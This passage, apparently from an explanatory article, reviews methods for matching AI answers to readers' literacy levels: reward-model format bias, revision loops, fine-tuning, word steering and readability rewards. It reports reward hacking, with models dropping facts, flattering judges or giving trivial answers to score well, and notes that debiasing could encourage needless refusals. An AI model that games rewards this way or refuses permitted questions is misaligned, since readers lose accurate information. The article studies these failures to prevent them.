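Longer answers may also contain more information, so the researchers took answers with a given feature, removed only that feature, and had models compare the two versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the one with a list 76% of the time. One reward model chose bold type in 98% of pairs. The people who voted also tended to prefer length, bold type, lists and exclamation marks, though less strongly than GPT-4.

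A small imbalance in the data can grow during training. Zhang and colleagues added comparisons in which the version with a list always won. These made up only 0.7% of the data, but the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. Assistants trained on biased scores then used more bold type and lists, because adding formatting is easier than making an answer more accurate.

### Correcting the reward model

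The bias persists in newer work. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model scored two explanations of why leaves change colour. The long, partly bold one, which attributed the change to an invented "autumn hormone", scored −3.0312, while the short, correct one scored −3.0468. By the usual formula, the false answer had a 50.4% chance of being preferred, so its formatting was just enough to offset a serious error.

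In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tested a reward model on pairs of right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. They then retrained it, giving some training comparisons more weight and others less. The table shows how often the model scored the right answer higher.

| Which answer was longer or more formatted | Standard training | After reweighting |
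|---|---|---|
| The right one | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The wrong one | 42.4% | 56.6% |

With standard training, the model did worse than guessing when the wrong answer looked better. Reweighting cut the gap between the top and bottom rows from 45 points to 17, but overall accuracy stayed about the same because the model relied less on style without getting better at recognising correct answers. It also became much worse at judging answers to sensitive questions that an assistant should answer, which could encourage needless refusals. Wang and colleagues traced that side effect to a small group of training comparisons.

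Other corrections have achieved less or gone too far. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correction that reduced the correlation between length and score only from 0.533 to 0.468. A simpler method subtracts 0.001 points for each character. The mould answer's warning about toxic gas has 74 characters, so including it would lower the score by 0.074 points, more than four times the difference between the two explanations of autumn leaves. Shinoda and colleagues avoided such losses by editing less than 2% of the reward model's internal units, but the edit barely changed how often the model chose a well-formatted wrong answer.

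*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on right and wrong solutions to school maths problems. An older model gave long solutions higher scores, while several newer ones gave them lower scores and sometimes ranked a long correct solution below a wrong one. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with an expression of doubt. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to drop honest qualifiers, which simplified answers already tend to lose.

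For an assistant to learn to adapt, the question has to include what the reader wants, and the best-scoring answer has to change with it. Otherwise, even a perfectly corrected reward model would give the mould answer the same score for every reader.

### Who the raters are

Developers want to know what their users prefer, but they usually rely on a small group of people to label the answers, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The work probably excludes many people who read with difficulty, because it consists of reading and comparing long answers. Raters also seldom have to use the answers. A rater comparing two answers about mould at a desk may choose the one with a table because it looks thorough, without finding out how hard it is to follow on a stepladder.

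Asking more specific questions may reduce these biases, which were weaker in a dataset where GPT-4 scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately. A developer could ask raters whether they could carry out the next step, instead of which answer they like better.

### Asking for a level in the prompt

The easiest method is to ask the model for the right kind of answer. *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 533 common health questions, such as "How can I quit smoking?", requesting answers at about grade 6 without medical terms. Ten of the 12 commercial models wrote below grade 6 for all four types of question, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between grades 7.7 and 9.4.

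The researchers then asked four models for answers at grades 6, 9, 12 and 15. The answers generally became harder as the requested grade rose, but were easier than requested, especially at the higher grades. The models also had trouble recognising difficult text.

The models were no better at choosing a level themselves. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite simple questions as a clinician might ask them. For example, "Is vaping actually bad for you?" became "Discuss the pathophysiology of e-cigarette lung injury." All four models were poor at recognizing that the clinician-style questions needed a technical answer, so an expert could get a beginner's answer despite using technical vocabulary.

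The direction of the error depends on the task and the model. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026), three newer models wrote reading passages for five target levels and landed in the requested range only 21–32% of the time. Their text was too easy at the two lowest levels and too hard at the other three, by as much as 11.6 grades. A developer therefore has to measure their own model's error before trying to correct it.

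### Measuring and revising

A revision loop checks the text after the model has written it and sends it back for changes. Zhou and colleagues built one in which the model did the writing and editing, and ordinary code made every decision:

1. The code averages four readability formulas and compares the result with the target range.
2. If the text misses the range, the model replaces words, changes sentence structure, or does both.
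3. The code checks how many of the original names, numbers and keywords remain.
4. It accepts the edit if enough remain and the text is closer to the target. Otherwise it tries another kind of edit.

The loop stops when the text reaches the target or after five rounds. In 240 runs it reached the target 92.5–98.8% of the time, depending on the model, and needed fewer than two rounds on average. The comparison with prompting is not quite fair, because the loop started with an existing passage while the prompted models wrote from scratch.

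The high success rate is also weak evidence of how difficult readers find the text. The loop edits until the formula gives the desired result, so it could succeed by splitting sentences at commas, as in the previous section's example. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their result is "close to tautological" as a claim about difficulty.

The check on content is weak too. It computes

fidelity = 0.45 × names kept + 0.35 × numbers kept + 0.20 × keywords kept

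and requires at least 0.72, or 0.85 for some edits. A rewrite that lost half its numbers but kept everything else would score 0.825. The check also looks only for missing items, so "decreased by 20 percent" could replace "increased by 20 percent". "Mix bleach with vinegar" would probably pass as a rewrite of "Never mix bleach with vinegar".

Producing each accepted text took about 8,800 to 19,600 tokens. The cost and delay are easier to justify for a leaflet or a standard answer that many people will read than for a live chat.

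### Fine-tuning on examples for each level

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired output. *Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) used it to make six versions of GPT-4o-mini, for levels from the first years of primary school to adulthood.

The researchers first needed answers at each level, which models do not reliably write on request. So they asked a model to answer each question in 54 ways, combining six levels with nine limits on sentence length. They then assigned each answer a level by a vote across seven readability formulas, arranged in three groups. If an answer intended for ten-year-olds came out harder, they put it in the set for older readers. They therefore trained each version of GPT-4o-mini on answers that had measured at its level.

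On average, the fine-tuned models hit the intended level 35.64 percentage points more often than prompting did. They answered multiple-choice science questions about as accurately as the original model. They also did better on a readability formula the researchers had not used for sorting, though that formula also measures word and sentence length.

The study surveyed 208 people, whose rankings of answers by difficulty largely matched the intended order. All had finished high school, and most were university students, so they were judging what children would understand. Some pointed out that an easy explanation of a computer-networking concept would still confuse a young child. Oh and colleagues agree that their method simplifies the language but not necessarily the idea.

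A developer should be careful about using these models for adults. An adult who reads at a third-grade level has an adult's knowledge and concerns, and may be insulted by an answer written for an eight-year-old. The training prompts also banned bullet points, so the models may have learned to avoid lists even where numbered steps would help.

### Steering word choice

Another method leaves the main model unchanged and adjusts its choice of words as it writes, like the one that kept Japanese conversations easy for learners. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, trained a small model on the eye movements of 107 native English speakers. It predicts how long readers will look at each word before moving on. The program combines that prediction with the main model's score for each possible continuation:

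total score = language score + weight × predicted reading time

Suppose "ventilate" has a language score of −1.0 and a predicted reading time of 0.6 on the model's scale, while "air" has −1.5 and 0.1. With a weight of −2 on reading time, the totals are −2.2 and −1.7, so the program chooses "air", which has the higher total. A positive weight would favour words that take longer to read.

In one story, the unsteered model wrote that a character had "always been the bridesmaid, never the bride". With a weight of −2, it wrote that the character had always "come in second place", which a second-language reader could follow without knowing the idiom.

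Twelve native speakers and 12 advanced second-language readers then read stories written with weights of −2, 0 and +2. Both groups read the steered text faster or slower as intended, but the method was better at making text harder than easier. Word length and familiarity explained nearly all of the effect. The easier stories also tended to have longer sentences, so the method does not simplify structure. With weights beyond 3 in either direction, the text sometimes became repetitive.

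None of the participants was a weak reader. The researchers suggest that eye movements from a particular group could eventually replace the general training data, but collecting enough of them would be slow and raise privacy questions.

### Rewarding easier health answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Qiu and colleagues used this reward:

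reward = −(|grade − 6| + medical terms + 50 × trivial)

"Grade" is the Flesch–Kincaid grade. "Medical terms" is the percentage of words that appear on a list of 2,058 professional terms. "Trivial" is 1 if another model judges that the answer contains no useful information, and 0 otherwise. Without the "Trivial" term, the model could earn a high score with a simple sentence that avoids the question.

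Suppose the model writes three answers to "Which medicines lower cholesterol?" The scores below are invented, and each 1% of medical terms counts as 1 point.

| Answer | Grade | Medical terms | Trivial? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names five kinds of medicine | 9 | 6% | No | −(3 + 6 + 0) = −9 |
| Names only statins | 6 | 2% | No | −(0 + 2 + 0) = −2 |
| "I can give you general information about cholesterol." | 8 | 3% | Yes | −(2 + 3 + 50) = −55 |

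The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Here the average is −22 and the standard deviation is 23.5, so the answers get +0.55, +0.85 and −1.40. Training makes both useful answers more likely, but increases the likelihood of the incomplete one more.

The problem gets worse once the model stops writing trivial answers. With only the first two answers in the group, the average is −5.5 and the standard deviation is 3.5. The complete answer now gets −1 and the incomplete one +1, so training makes the complete answer less likely.

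This happened in one answer about cholesterol medicines, which after training still named statins but merged the other kinds into a vague sentence. Qiu and colleagues had trained the model with a variant of GRPO that puts three times as much weight on professional terms as on other words. On average, the training lowered the reading grade level of answers by 41% and the share of medical terms by 73%.

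They measured accuracy by having another model answer multiple-choice questions using only the text of each health answer. The table compares a simple prompt with the trained versions of two small models.

| Type of question | Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen2.5 7B, prompt | Qwen2.5 7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 73.0% | 64.8% | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| Facts | 74.6% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 76.3% |
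| Definitions | 86.6% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 91.0% |
| Reasons | 82.6% | 75.4% | 79.7% | 82.6% |

Llama lost accuracy on every type of question, while Qwen did better than with the prompt. One likely reason is that Qwen's prompted answers were already well below grade 6, and the reward moved them back up. So a target grade can keep a model that oversimplifies from losing content, but the reward has no term for missing facts.

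### Rewarding a target range and a simulated reader

Song, Anik and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking at the Right Level*, trained models to reply to health misinformation, mostly about COVID-19, for people with low, medium or high health literacy. Their reward has two equal parts:

reward = 0.5 × readability + 0.5 × preference

Readability uses the Flesch Reading Ease score, on which higher numbers mean easier text. The targets are 80–100 for low literacy, 60–79 for medium and 0–59 for high. A smooth curve gives the most credit in the middle of the range:

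readability = σ((F − L) ÷ s) − σ((F − R) ÷ s)

F is the text's score, L and R are the ends of the range, and σ is a function that rises gradually from 0 to 1. The value of s controls how sharply credit falls near the ends. If s is 5, a text for the low-literacy group gets a credit of 0.76 at a score of 90, 0.48 at 80 and 0.12 at 70.

For the preference half, GPT-4o-mini plays a reader at the chosen level and rates the reply from 1 to 5. The full system also looks up evidence at a suitable reading level before it writes. The table compares the full system with a prompt alone. Distance is how far, on average, replies fell outside the target range, so lower is better.

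| Model | Distance, prompt → full system | Preference, prompt → full system | Factual accuracy, prompt → full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.74 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.74 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.66 → 2.06 | 0.73 → 0.74 | 83% → 90% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.55 → 1.31 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 54% → 71% |

The smallest model improved most. Qwen moved further from its target range. The preference score made up half of the reward but hardly changed for the two larger models. The gain in accuracy can't all come from the reward, because looking up evidence alone also improved accuracy.

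Song and colleagues compared the simulated ratings with ratings from people at each literacy level and found correlations of 0.61 to 0.68. That supports using the simulation to compare drafts. But the ratings measure whether someone finds a reply clear and helpful, not whether they understood it.

### How models exploit the rewards, and what to add

A readability reward favors short words whether or not the answer keeps the facts. A preference reward may instead favor a style the judge likes. If GPT-4 is the judge, its higher scores for bold type and lists could bring back the format bias the developer has just tried to remove. Two experts who read the best replies from Song and colleagues noticed that many began with phrases such as "Thank you for sharing", which may please a judge but delay the answer for a slow reader.

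The four additions below are proposals.

**Fact retention.** In the cholesterol example, the incomplete answer scores 7 points higher but omits four kinds of medicine, so a penalty would have to exceed 1.75 points per omitted kind to reverse the order. Safety facts need a stricter rule that gives an answer without a necessary warning the lowest reward in its group, however easy it is to read. The multiple-choice check from Qiu and colleagues could help detect omissions during training, although they used it only for evaluation.

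**Equal accuracy.** The developer can run the paired user test during training and base the reward on the less accurate answer. Suppose accuracy is 90% for graduates and 80% for school-leavers. Rewarding average accuracy would give equal credit for a five-point gain in either group. Using the less accurate answer instead directs training towards the school-leavers, and the model can't raise its reward by making the graduates' answers worse.

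To penalise condescension, an automated judge can mark down needless praise, comments on the reader's ability and unjustified refusals, while people check a sample of its decisions. The model being trained may learn to avoid the phrases the judge recognises but still leave options out of its answers. Fein and colleagues corrected length biases with a simple change inside the reward model, but the same method did not work well for flattery, and condescension may be similarly hard to isolate.

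Adults with low literacy, second-language readers, screen-reader users and experts should compare answers written for them, and preferably use each one to carry out a task. Even a small set of these comparisons might matter, since adding comparisons that made up 0.7% of the data was enough to change how a reward model scored lists. But those added comparisons all showed the same preference, and real readers will disagree more.

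### User profiles or explicit requests

A developer can train a model to adapt to a profile ("I left school at 16") or to a request ("Use easy words"). Profiles require less effort from the reader, and they could help people who are embarrassed to ask for an easier answer. But training on profiles teaches the model to associate a person's background with a kind of answer. Models already make poor guesses from income and other irrelevant details, and this training could reinforce those guesses.

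Oh and colleagues specified the reader's level, as did Song and colleagues, so neither study shows that a model can safely infer it. Even when the level is specified, stereotypes can enter through the training signal, because GPT-4o-mini, when playing a person with low health literacy, rewards the answers it predicts such a person would like.

Requests are the safer basis for training because they describe the answer. The developer can also include profiles that should make no difference, so that the model learns to ignore them:

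| Message | Answer to train towards |
|---|---|
| "Can I use bleach on tiles?" | The plain default, with the warning first |
| "I left school at 16. Can I use bleach on tiles?" | The same answer |
| "I have a master's degree. Can I use bleach on tiles?" | The same answer |
| "Use very easy words. Can I use bleach on tiles?" | The same facts in easier words |
| "I'm a surveyor. Is fRsi of 0.67 a mould risk?" | A technical answer, because the question itself is technical |

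Writing plainly by default already helps people who would never ask for an easier answer, so the model doesn't need to learn to guess who has trouble reading.

### A training recipe

The steps below start with the cheapest. A developer can stop as soon as the answers pass the release tests in the previous section.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Write a plain default and request-based instructions in the prompt, then measure the results. | Tested. Prompts change difficulty but often miss the target level. |
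| 2. For standard answers, add a loop that measures and revises. | Tested on reading passages by Zhou and colleagues, using formulas and not readers. |
| 3. Replace the loop's keyword check with a list of essential facts, including how strongly the original states each one. | Proposal. |
| 4. Fine-tune on answers sorted by their measured difficulty. | Tested by Oh and colleagues for school levels. Using it for adults who read with difficulty is a proposal. |
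| 5. Add pairs in which an irrelevant profile changes and the answer stays the same. | Proposal. |
| 6. Correct the reward model for format bias, and check that it doesn't now penalise long correct answers. | Tested, with losses on some kinds of question. |
| 7. Use reinforcement learning with a target range for readability. | Tested by Qiu and colleagues and Song and colleagues on small models, with mixed results. |
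| 8. Give the lowest reward to answers that omit a safety fact, and score each pair of users by the worse answer. | Proposal. |
| 9. Penalise condescension, with people checking the judge. | Proposal. |
| 10. Collect comparisons and task results from each group of readers, and retrain on them. | Proposal. |

Steering word choice is an optional extra for developers who control how their model generates text. Säuberli and colleagues tested it on fluent readers, so using it for people who read with difficulty is also a proposal.
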